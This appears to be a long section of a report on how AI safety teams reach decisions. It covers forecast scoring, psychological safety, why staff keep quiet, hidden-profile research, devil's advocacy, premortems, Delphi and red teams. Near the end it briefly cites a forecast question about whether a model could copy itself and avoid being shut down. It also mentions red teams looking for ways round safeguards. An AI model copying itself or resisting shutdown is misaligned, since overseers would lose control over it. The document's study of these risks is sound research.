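In an interview with Beck (2017), Philip Tetlock added that people must respect the audience. He said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

An analyst whose manager wants to release on Tuesday meets none of the three conditions. She knows what he thinks. If she has no view yet, the easiest way to satisfy him is to adopt his, and she may do so sincerely. Working professionals seem to respond to this kind of pressure. In the experiment in *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting. Accountability could lead them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to rather than the most accurate information.

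If the analyst could not guess her audience's opinion, she would have to prepare for objections from both directions. The manager can help by keeping his preference to himself until she has written down her estimate, but this has limits because everyone knows the company makes money from releases. Having her explain the estimate to two reviewers who have disagreed about past models may help more, since she can't please both by leaning one way.

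The second condition fails if the manager is satisfied whenever the answer allows a launch. A reviewer who judged her reasoning would ask whether she had looked for bugs in both runs, and give her the same credit for a careful 5% as for a careful 30%. But Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, warn that judging people on process can turn into a ritual in which they focus on looking rigorous. Official standards for US intelligence analysts, for example, require them to express uncertainty and, where appropriate, include alternative analyses. An analyst can comply by adding a paragraph on an alternative she never took seriously. A reviewer would learn more by asking which result would have changed her mind, and whether she ran the test that could have produced it.

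The company should tell her before the first test that she will have to explain her reasoning. If the manager asks her to defend her estimate only after she has put 5% in her draft report, she will probably look for reasons why 5% was right. If a later result conflicts with her draft, someone else should make a fresh estimate.

Tetlock and Mellers add that accountability may change which mistakes people make without reducing them overall. The test in the previous section flagged 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. Suppose the company gets into trouble for missing a dangerous model, and the evaluator responds by lowering the score at which she raises the alarm. If scores for the two kinds of model follow bell curves of equal width, catching 95% of the dangerous ones means flagging 32% of the harmless ones, since she is no better at telling them apart. The change may still be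 right, because a missed danger can do far more harm than a false alarm, but the leadership should choose that balance openly rather than leave her to infer it from who was blamed last time.

### Why an honest forecast scores best

Companies can also judge analysts on their results, which requires forecasts that can be scored. Tetlock and Mellers think this helps protect dissenters, because someone who suffers for an unpopular forecast can get credit when it proves correct.

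The Brier score works for this. On a yes-or-no question, it is enough to square the gap between the probability given to "yes" and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The tournament also added the squared gap for "no", which only doubles every score. Suppose an analyst believes there is a 30% chance that an outside tester will get past a model's safeguards within a month. If she reports 30%, she expects a penalty of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If she reports 10% to please her manager, she expects a penalty of 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25.

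The same holds for any belief. If she believes the probability is *p* and reports *r*, her expected penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)². Her report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when she reports what she believes. Exaggerating the danger raises her expected penalty as much as playing it down by the same amount.

The incentive to report honestly is weak, though. Reporting 25% instead of 30% adds only 0.0025 to the expected penalty, which an analyst may accept to keep a meeting pleasant. Scores also depend heavily on luck. The safeguards will hold seven times in ten, and the analyst who said 10% will then score better than the one who said 30%. A company that compares analysts after a single launch will therefore usually reward the wrong one. After about 84 independent questions of this kind, the honest forecaster has a 98% chance of being ahead.

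Scoring can still help an analyst who is honestly mistaken. If events she rates 5% likely keep happening 30% of the time, the record will show it, and Tetlock and Mellers cite evidence that even one round of feedback can substantially improve calibration. They also expect people to game the scores, for instance by adding easy questions or counting an error as "almost right". To prevent this, someone outside the team should choose the questions and write down beforehand how to settle them. Ranking individuals could also lead analysts to hoard information, and scoring the whole team instead would discourage hoarding.

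### Letting employees bet

A company can collect its employees' forecasts through a prediction market, where they trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1, a price of 30 cents suggests that traders put the probability at roughly 30%. Employees who think the price is wrong can profit by correcting it.

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz, 2015) studied markets that Google, Ford and an unnamed third firm ran among their own staff. The markets predicted better than the firms' experts, with average squared errors up to 25% smaller. The training studies lack this kind of evidence from working organisations. But traders at Google were too optimistic about outcomes that would be good for the company. Such errors tended to shrink as traders gained experience.

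Prediction markets cancel out mistakes that differ from person to person, but they do little to correct optimism about the company, which nearly everyone shares and which is the most dangerous error for a safety team. They are also more likely to work for sales figures and deadlines, which many employees know something about, than for a hacking test that five people understand. When so few people have relevant knowledge, asking each of them to write down a probability and explain it is simpler, and it gives the leadership reasons that a market price would not.

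### Catastrophes are too rare to score

The forecasts that matter most to a safety team are the hardest to check. Suppose each release has a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe, and one analyst estimates the risk at 1% while another estimates it at 0.1%. There is an 82% chance that 20 releases will pass without a catastrophe, and if they do, the second analyst will have the better Brier score despite being wrong by a factor of ten. The first analyst can only get the better score after a catastrophe has happened.

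A forecast can also change what it predicts. If an analyst warns that a release is dangerous and the company delays it, nobody finds out whether she was right. If the company adds safeguards and nothing goes wrong, her good warning looks like a false alarm. Tetlock and Mellers list both problems among the standard objections to scoring intelligence analysts. They reply that rough measures with known limits are much better than none.

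The team can score questions that are closer to its daily work and have answers within weeks:

- Will the model solve at least eight of the twenty hacking tasks if it gets better tools and more time?
- Will a second team that repeats the test reach the same conclusion about the alert threshold?
- Will an outside tester get past the safeguards within a month of release?
- Will the company have to restrict a feature within 90 days because of misuse?

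The first question would have been useful in the invented case. If each evaluator had written down a probability before the rerun, a score of nine would have shown who had misjudged the model, and it would have been harder to claim afterwards that the result was unsurprising. The last two questions apply only if the release goes ahead, so the team should cancel them if it doesn't.

An analyst who does well on these questions has earned some trust on the larger one, but perhaps not much. Tetlock and Mellers report that forecasters who are accurate in one area are only slightly more likely to be accurate in another, and they expect different methods to work for common and rare events. An evaluator who predicts test scores very well can still be badly wrong about what an attacker would do with the model.

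## Why do people who see a problem keep quiet?

The evaluator who has revised her estimate to 30% still has to decide whether to tell anyone. Suppose she thinks speaking at Friday's meeting would raise the chance of a proper check by *p*. *B* is how much she values the check, and *C* is how much she minds the awkwardness or lost favour that speaking would bring. If she weighs these rationally, she speaks when *p* × *B* is greater than *C*. If *B* is ten times *C*, she speaks when doing so would raise the chance of a check by more than 10 percentage points. If a hostile chair triples *C*, the threshold rises to 30 points.

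Someone who sees a problem may keep quiet because she is afraid or because she expects nothing to change. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, similarly proposed that to admit an error, people must believe that their team won't reject them and that it can do something useful with the information.

### The hospital units with the most errors

Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson came to this subject through an unexpected result. In a study published in 1996, she predicted that better-led hospital units would have fewer drug errors, but they had more errors on record. Trained investigators tracked eight units in two teaching hospitals for six months and found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of the study, gives a correlation of .74 between error rates and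 how highly staff rated their nurse manager's coaching.

Hospital units with better coaching probably recorded more errors because their staff hid fewer of them. Coaching correlated .79 with errors that the investigators knew about only from voluntary reports, compared with .31 for errors that also showed up in patients' charts. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, visited the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, with one exception. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) quotes a nurse from one of the stricter units who had made a mistake: "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad."

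Eight units is a small sample, and Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors they revealed. For the same reason, a fall in the number of concerns an AI safety team raises doesn't show that the models have become safer.

### How much does psychological safety matter?

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting errors or disagreeing, without being punished. Edmondson measured it in 51 teams at a manufacturing company with survey items such as "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you". Answers tended to be similar within a team but differed between teams. A company-wide average could therefore hide a team of evaluators who are afraid to speak up.

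Teams with more psychological safety said they did more to seek feedback, share information and discuss errors (r = .80). The correlation was still .60 when outside observers rated this behaviour. Psychological safety also correlated .47 with observers' ratings of team performance.

Frazier and colleagues (2017) pooled 136 samples from studies of psychological safety. After they corrected for unreliable measurement, psychological safety correlated at .52 with sharing information but only .31 with voice, or speaking up about problems at work. It therefore accounts for about 10% of the variation in how much people speak up, so a team can feel safe and still say little.

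Role clarity, or how well people know what their job requires, had one of the stronger correlations (.63 for individuals and .51 for teams). This doesn't show that clearer roles make people feel safe, but an evaluator plausibly takes a smaller social risk by objecting if everyone knows that objecting is part of her job.

### Fear and futility

*Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) found that speaking up and staying silent are nearly independent, with a correlation of −.15 across earlier studies, so whatever increases one need not reduce the other. Although a person either speaks or withholds on a single issue, over several months she may raise ten problems and hide three, while a colleague who has noticed no problems does neither.

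Voice and silence also seem to have different main causes. Sherf and colleagues compared psychological safety with perceived impact, the belief that speaking up will change something. The table, based on Psych Safety's summary of the paper, shows how much each contributed to the variation that the researchers' models explained, not to all the variation in people's behaviour.

| | Perceived impact | Psychological safety |
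|---|---|---|
| Voice | 67% | 28% |
| Silence | 11% | 85% |

This evidence suggests that reducing the downside of speaking up (*C*) and improving the chance of being heard (*p*) have different effects, whereas simply weighing *p* × *B* against *C* treats them as interchangeable. A company that promises not to punish anyone may learn about more of the problems that people were hiding, but get few new suggestions if staff think nobody reads them. Visibly acting on suggestions may bring in many more of them, but staff may still hide a test result that would embarrass a vice-president.

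Data from American hospitals fit the idea that people keep quiet when they expect speaking up to have no impact. AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US government agency, describes a study in which how often staff thought errors were reported was most strongly linked to feedback about errors and learning from them. This is a reason for a safety team to tell an evaluator what happened to her last concern before asking for the next one.

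### Rules that nobody states

Some people don't weigh anything before they stay silent. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, interviewed employees of a large corporation and found that many held back even suggestions that would help the company. They traced this to beliefs about speaking up that people take for granted and rarely test. They developed survey measures for five:

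- The boss feels attached to the current way of doing things and will take criticism of it personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you raise a problem.
- You should not go over your boss's head.
- You should not embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will damage your career.

These beliefs helped predict silence even after the researchers accounted for other known influences. According to the study, as quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, people may feel "a sense of inappropriateness" rather than intense fear.

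The rule that people need solid data before they speak up is especially harmful in a safety team. The evaluator in the invented case has one surprising rerun five days before a launch, and by the time she has solid data, the model will be public. Staying quiet could feel to her like scientific caution. If her manager says "my door is always open," she may assume he means for people who have finished their analysis, so he would have to say that he wants to hear about unfinished results.

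Detert and Edmondson suggested that people learn these rules early, from parents, teachers and coaches. In *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, Knoll, Neves and colleagues surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams and found that members of the same team tend to share the rules. Teams also held them less strongly when they saw their manager as open. The survey can't show whether open managers weaken the rules or teams with weaker rules see their managers as more open. But if people partly learn the rules at work, a manager may be able to change them.

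It is harder to say whether people's beliefs about speaking up are accurate. Nieberle and Fladerer note in *Voice Echoes* that researchers have only recently begun to focus on what happens to people after they speak up. People who always stay silent also can't test their beliefs through their own experience.

### Ten witnesses can be worse than two

Speaking up often benefits everyone who shares the concern, while the drawbacks fall only on the speaker. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose several evaluators have noticed the same flaw in a report. Each would gain the same amount if somebody mentioned it, but anyone who does loses a fifth of that gain. Each would rather speak up than let the flaw go through, but would prefer that a colleague do it.

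If the people who see a problem all behave alike and can't coordinate, the stable outcome is for each to speak with the same probability. At that probability, speaking and waiting must be equally attractive, or everyone would switch to the better option. Speaking guarantees 80% of the gain. Waiting does as well on average only if there is an 80% chance that somebody else speaks, which means a 20% chance that all the others stay silent.

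With two witnesses, each therefore stays silent 20% of the time, and both do so 4% of the time. With ten, the chance that the other nine all stay silent must be 20%, so each stays silent about 84% of the time. All ten stay silent with probability 0.2 × 0.84, or about 17%. In general, if the loss from speaking is a fraction *c* of the gain and there are *n* witnesses, nobody speaks with probability *c* raised to the power *n*/(*n* − 1).

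Under these assumptions, if 200 readers of Anthropic's unredacted risk report noticed the same flaw, each would object less than 1% of the time, and the chance that nobody objected would be just under 20%. A larger readership does make it more likely that somebody notices the flaw.

Experiments support only part of the prediction. In laboratory experiments reported in 2017, Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, but the chance that nobody volunteered did not rise as the theory predicts. Real witnesses also differ in how much they care and how much they risk, and they can talk to each other. The safer conclusion is that each person feels less responsible in a larger group, so a company shouldn't assume that 200 readers will raise many more objections than ten. Making one named person responsible for raising a type of problem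 removes the dilemma, since she knows that nobody else will do it.

### What one ally changes

Someone who sees a problem may also doubt their own judgment when their colleagues seem untroubled. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The other people in the room worked for Asch and sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. Participants gave that wrong answer too in about 37% of those rounds, although people judging the lines alone almost never made a mistake. About a quarter of the participants never gave in.

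Asch then gave the participant one ally who answered correctly. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) reports that participants with this ally went along with the majority only about a quarter as often. A dissenter whose answer was even more wrong than the majority's also made participants much more independent. The first objection in a meeting can therefore be useful even when it is wrong, because it makes the next one easier.

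Rod Bond and Peter Smith pooled 133 experiments of this kind in 1996 and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. The comparison with a safety team is also imperfect because a test result is often harder to interpret than the length of a line. If nine competent colleagues have studied the result of nine solved tasks and see no problem, the evaluator should worry less. But if they have merely said nothing, each may be reassured by the others' silence. She can't tell which has happened unless they give their views separately, and a later section covers ways to arrange that.

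In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the Yale psychologist Irving Janis studied American foreign-policy failures, including the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He argued that close-knit groups of advisers can come to value agreement more than realistically assessing the alternatives. Members censor their own doubts, take silence for consent and put pressure on anyone who objects.

Janis's theory of groupthink became famous, but experiments have given it weak support. Matie Flowers tested part of it in 1977 and found that groups proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts when their leader encouraged open discussion. Whether the group was close-knit made no difference, though this is central to Janis's theory. In a 1998 review of 25 years of research, Marlene Turner and Anthony Pratkanis found that studies rarely produced the full pattern Janis described. Laboratory groups lack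 the history and high stakes of a president's advisers, so these results don't prove him wrong. Still, they make it unwise to diagnose groupthink in a safety team just because its members like each other and agree. It is better to check how the leader runs the discussion.

### Can surveys tell us why people are silent?

Most studies of speaking up and staying silent rely on surveys, and often the same person rates both the team and her own behaviour. Someone who is happy at work may rate everything highly, which creates a correlation between feeling safe and speaking up even if feeling safe has no effect.

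Frazier and colleagues found signs of this problem. Psychological safety correlated .45 with good relations with leaders when one person rated both, but .29 when different people rated them. It correlated .40 with individual task performance when someone rated the performance, but only .07 when researchers used objective measures. Published studies also reported a much stronger link with performance than unpublished ones (.54 compared with .19), which suggests that weak results often go unpublished.

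These comparisons are about leadership and performance, so they don't show that the link with voice is equally inflated. Sherf and colleagues have somewhat stronger evidence about cause and effect because they also followed people for six months. Perceived impact and psychological safety predicted later voice and silence, but not the reverse.

Another objection is that teams can have too much psychological safety. Liat Eldor, Michal Hodor and Peter Cappelli reported in 2023 that, beyond a moderate level, more psychological safety was associated with worse performance on routine tasks. This association was weaker where people felt collectively accountable for their work. Edmondson had similarly noted in 1999 that in highly repetitive work, seeking feedback and experimenting may not be worth the time they take.

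Some safety work is routine, such as running the same tests on every version of a model, and a team that debates the procedure each time will finish late. Interpreting an unexpected score is not routine. A manager can insist that people follow the test procedure exactly and still welcome any doubt about what the results mean.

### What is different for AI safety staff?

Nobody appears to have measured whether AI safety staff speak up or keep quiet about problems, so the evidence is mostly indirect. Some of it comes from *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in June 2024. The signatories wrote that some of them reasonably feared retaliation, and six withheld their names. People who sign such letters are not typical employees, but the letter shows that some people at one or both companies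 were afraid.

Many safety staff join because they believe in the company's mission. That belief should give them more reason to speak up, because they care more about catching a dangerous model. But it can also discourage objections. An evaluator who accepts Anthropic's argument against one company pausing alone may think that delaying her own company's launch would make the world less safe, and so see less value in an objection that might delay it.

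Friendships can make it harder to speak up. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in 2003, mostly from outside technology, and found that fear of damaging a relationship was among the most common reasons for silence. An evaluator who thinks a launch should wait may have to say so to friends on the product team who have spent months on it. Edmondson warned against confusing psychological safety with closeness, since people in a close group may be less willing to challenge each other.

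Staff can also have a lot to lose if they are dismissed for objecting. Part of their pay is often equity, a share in the company that they earn over several years. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's exit agreements had threatened to take back equity that departing staff had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI then said it would not enforce those terms. Foreign staff may also need the job to stay in the country. Under a US rule from 2017, workers on the common H-1B visa who lose their jobs have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave. An evaluator may be unlikely to be dismissed for one awkward question, but she may still keep quiet because she would lose so much if it happened.

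Finally, an evaluator may stay silent now so that she can have more influence later. James Thomson, who had worked on East Asia policy at the State Department and the White House, called this the "effectiveness trap" in *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, a 1968 essay in *The Atlantic*. Officials who doubted the war held back on one decision so that their superiors would listen to them on the next. This reasoning is sometimes right, because someone who objects to everything does lose influence. But an evaluator can make the same argument before every launch, and if she always accepts it, she will never use the influence she is saving. She could guard against this by writing down in advance which result would make her object, and showing it to a colleague who will ask about it when the result arrives.

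## Which ways of organising disagreement improve a group's decisions?

A team can overlook a finding even when nobody is afraid to mention it. People in meetings mostly discuss what they all already know, so a fact that only one of them knows may never come up. Psychologists study this with "hidden profiles", group decisions in which the best option looks worse to each member than it would to someone with all the facts.

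The table below adapts an example from *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) to a safety review. Three reviewers must decide whether to hold a model back or release it. There are seven reasons to hold it (numbered) and four to release it (lettered), all equally good.

| | Reviewer X knows | Reviewer Y knows | Reviewer Z knows | Together they know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
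| Reasons to hold | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 6, 7 | 7 reasons |
| Reasons to release | a, b, c, d | a, b, c, d | a, b, c, d | 4 reasons |

Each reviewer knows three reasons to hold the model and four to release it, so each starts out in favour of release. They will discover that the case for holding it is stronger only if they tell each other the reasons to hold it that they don't all know (reasons 2 to 7).

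Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows. A fact that all three know will come up 66% of the time, because any of them can mention it, but a fact that only one reviewer knows will come up 30% of the time. On average, the reviewers will mention 2.6 reasons to release the model and 2.5 to hold it. In a meeting of ten, a fact that everyone knew would come up 97% of the time, while a fact that only one person knew would still come up 30% of the time.

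People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, and repetition can give those facts too much weight. If three reviewers each mention the same clean test result, it can sound like three reasons for release. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* describes people's failure to correct for such repetition as a cause of bad group decisions.

### Eighty-three per cent against eighteen

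Stasser and Titus had students meet in groups of four to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each. When every student read everything, 83% of the groups chose A. In other groups, each student read all of A's bad points but only two of his good ones. Together, the four students still had all the information, and the researchers had warned them that the descriptions they read might differ. Only 18% of these groups chose A.

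Discussion didn't correct the students' first impressions. Where the researchers had made candidate B look best to everyone, 61% of students preferred him before the discussion and 75% afterwards. Seven of the 38 groups with divided information chose A, but each included at least two members who had preferred A before the discussion.

Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod pooled 65 studies of this kind in 2012 and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, which cites this result, also reports that larger groups typically talked for longer and spent more of the discussion on shared information, but didn't necessarily make better decisions.

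A longer meeting with more people is therefore a poor remedy. Winquist and Larson (*Information pooling*, 1998) asked groups of three which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award, and found that only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. The chair of a safety review could ask each person, "What do you know about this model that the rest of us probably don't?" Psychological safety would make the question easier to answer, but somebody still has to ask it, because a reviewer may not realise that her colleagues haven't seen what she has.

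### Appointing someone to disagree

A devil's advocate is a group member assigned to attack the recommendation the group favours. In dialectical inquiry, someone identifies the assumptions behind the recommendation, reverses them and builds a rival recommendation, and the group debates both. If the team in the invented hacking case leaned towards release, a devil's advocate would explain why the score of three might understate what the model can do. A colleague using dialectical inquiry would assume that attackers have better tools than the official run allowed, and propose a different launch plan on that basis.

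In 1990, Charles Schwenk pooled the experiments on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that, in past research, both methods worked better than having a group rely on expert advice that nobody argues against.

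It is less clear which method is better. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan found in 1986 that dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro reported the opposite for 25 groups, though the groups with a devil's advocate took longer to produce their plans. A team with five days left might still prefer a devil's advocate, because one person can criticise a plan without writing another.

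Both methods can damage working relationships. In Schweiger's study, groups that only sought consensus made worse recommendations but were happier with them and more willing to keep working together. In the experiment in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that discussed freely, but had more personal conflict. The paper recommends using a devil's advocate only in teams that already welcome criticism, and warns that it may help less when the hidden profile is stronger. A devil's advocate can criticise a recommendation only with the facts she knows, which may not include the most important one.

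*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, November 2026) tested an AI model as a facilitator. In the study, 138 groups of three used an online chat to choose among candidates for a faculty job. In two thirds of the groups, the model summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It didn't know who the best candidate was. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of the groups with the model and 32.6% of those without it.

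Because the model did three jobs, the experiment can't show how much the devil's advocacy contributed. The groups were also made up of strangers whose only stake was a bonus. When the model addressed the whole group, members shared an average of only 2.3 of the six facts about the best candidate that only one member had received, compared with 1.7 without the model.

### Is a real dissenter better?

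Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks a devil's advocate is a poor substitute for someone who really disagrees. In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), an extract from her book in Spirituality & Health, she writes that people want to "clone" the stimulating effects of dissent without the conflict it brings. She also told Behavioral Scientist, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

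In 2001, Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared authentic dissent, from someone who holds the minority view, with the same arguments from a devil's advocate, someone assigned to make them. Groups with an authentic dissenter produced more and better solutions. They did so even when compared with groups that knew the devil's advocate privately agreed with the position she was arguing, which suggests that assigning the role weakens the effect. In an earlier experiment, a devil's advocate had mainly led people to think of more support for their original view.

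Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey reached a similar conclusion in 2002 in a study of 201 employees and managers from various organisations. Groups of three chose what further information to read about a decision. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop them from reading mainly what supported their favoured option. Choosing what to read is similar to a safety team's choice of which test to run next, but the researchers did not measure whether the groups made good decisions.

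The best evidence on decisions comes from *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), in which 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates.

| Group | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All members first preferred the same wrong candidate | 7% (2 of 28) |
| Members disagreed, but none preferred the best candidate | 26% (12 of 46) |
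| Members disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 62% (26 of 42) |
| All members had the full information from the start | 100% (19 of 19) |

Disagreement helped even when everybody was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and covered 71% of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. In one group that agreed, the members named their favourite, found that they had all chosen the same person and stopped without exchanging any information.

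The difference between 7% and 26% is only just statistically significant, and Stasser and Titus had found no benefit when they split their groups between two wrong candidates. There is stronger evidence that having a member who is right helps a group. But assignment to groups was not entirely random, so a member who had picked the best candidate on her own may also have been better at persuading others.

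A company can't make people disagree sincerely, but it can find those who already do. Before a review, the chair could find the person whose private estimate differs most from the rest and ask her to speak first. If nobody disagrees, the team can ask an evaluator from another project to read the evidence and form her own view. A devil's advocate is a reasonable fallback, and objecting is less risky for someone assigned to do it.

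### Imagining that the launch has failed

The psychologist Gary Klein described the premortem in *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. Before a project starts, its leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down why. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until they have shared them all, and the leader uses the list to improve the plan.

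In a safety review, the leader might say, "It is six weeks after the release, and we have withdrawn the model because criminals used it to break into a hospital. What happened?" This lets an evaluator show her skill by explaining a disaster she would feel awkward predicting.

Klein cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington as evidence that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. But the study measured the number and kind of reasons people gave, not whether the reasons were right. In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 people assess a plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons did. That helps if people were too confident, but the experiment didn't show that they then made better decisions.

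In a premortem, team members also list only reasons why the launch might go wrong, so the exercise could make them more cautious without making them more accurate. The team can add a second round in which members imagine that the company delayed the model for two months and the worry turned out to be a scoring bug, then list reasons why that might have happened. If the second list is more convincing and includes a check that takes an afternoon, the team should run the check.

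### Estimates before talk

In the Delphi method, experts answer a question separately and in writing. A coordinator then shows them the spread of answers and the reasons, without names, and they answer again. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the method in the 1950s. In an early trial, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The highest estimate was about a hundred times the lowest in the first round and about twice the lowest in the last. This convergence doesn't show that the final estimates were accurate, and nobody could check whether they were.

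Later experiments used questions with known answers. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed them in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than the plain average of separate estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies, less accurate in one and about equal in two. Many participants were students answering general-knowledge questions, which are much easier to score than the risks of a new model.

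Writing down estimates before discussion helps partly because it stops people from copying each other's mistakes. If five evaluators' errors are unrelated, averaging their estimates cuts the typical error by 55%. If their errors correlate at .5, perhaps because they all heard the manager's opinion first, averaging cuts it by only 23%. With the same correlation, averaging fifty evaluators' estimates would cut it by only 29%.

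A team that collects only probability estimates can still miss a hidden profile. Suppose three evaluators each start at a 5% chance that a model is dangerous. Each runs a different test and gets a flag that is eight times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one. Each then estimates 30%, so the average is 30%. But if the tests make unrelated mistakes, the three flags together multiply the odds by 8 × 8 × 8, or 512, and the evaluators should be 96% sure that the model is dangerous. If all three tests used the same leaked tasks, the flags are one piece of evidence and 30% is about right. The evaluators can't tell which number to use until they compare their tests and results.

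On the form, each person should therefore give a probability, the evidence behind it and anything she thinks her colleagues haven't seen. PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively* reports that people who try to recall relevant information before a meeting are more likely to mention facts that only they know. After the meeting, everyone should write a second estimate in private, so that the leadership can tell whether the people who stopped arguing changed their minds.

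### Sending in a red team

In AI companies, "red teaming" usually means attacking a model to find out what it can be made to do. Military planners and intelligence agencies also use red teams to attack plans and arguments. A separate group takes the opponent's side and tries to show how the plan would fail. In a safety review, the red team would attack the safety case, for instance by looking for a way round a safeguard the case relies on.

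A red team has more time and independence than a devil's advocate at a meeting, but there is little experimental evidence on whether it improves decisions. Its supporters mostly rely on individual cases. In Millennium Challenge, an American military exercise in 2002, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the opposing force and sank 16 ships in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next. He had found a real weakness, but the people whose plan he was testing controlled the rules. A safety team can reduce the risk of such interference by letting its red team choose its own methods and send its findings directly to whoever decides whether to release the model.

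A group can also be too reassured when a red team finds nothing. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a safety case has a serious flaw, and the red team would find such a flaw half the time. If it finds none, the chance of a flaw falls only to 25%. The Decision Lab's *Guiding Effective Group Decision-Making Strategies*, a consultancy's advice on meetings, suggests "five-minute red teaming". If the team had a 10% chance of finding the flaw in five minutes, finding nothing would lower the probability from 40% to only about 38%. A company could estimate its red team's success rate by planting known flaws in old safety cases and counting how many the team finds.

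### Two camps argue about AI risk

Adversarial collaboration brings together people who disagree to work out what would settle the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute tried it on AI risk in April and May 2023, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 people who were very worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100, and 11 who were sceptical. The worried group were experts in the field, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events.

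Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. They also looked for cruxes, which are short-term questions whose answers would change their minds about the long-term risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even these small changes may have had little to do with the arguments. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

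Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Both thought powerful AI was about 90% likely to arrive by 2100, but they disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in every relevant way, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Their estimates of the chance of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including ones short of extinction, were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

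The two groups also reasoned from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find before 2030 that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Most of the disagreement therefore seemed likely to remain, whatever the participants observed by 2030.

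These estimates come from 22 people and date from early 2023. In September 2025 the institute checked forecasts from its 2022 tournament, where it had first noticed the disagreement. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, both superforecasters and experts had badly underestimated near-term AI progress, and the superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that occurred. This counts against the assumption that change is usually slow. It doesn't show that the worried group was right about extinction, because the experts were also wrong about near-term progress and most of the dispute was not about near-term progress.

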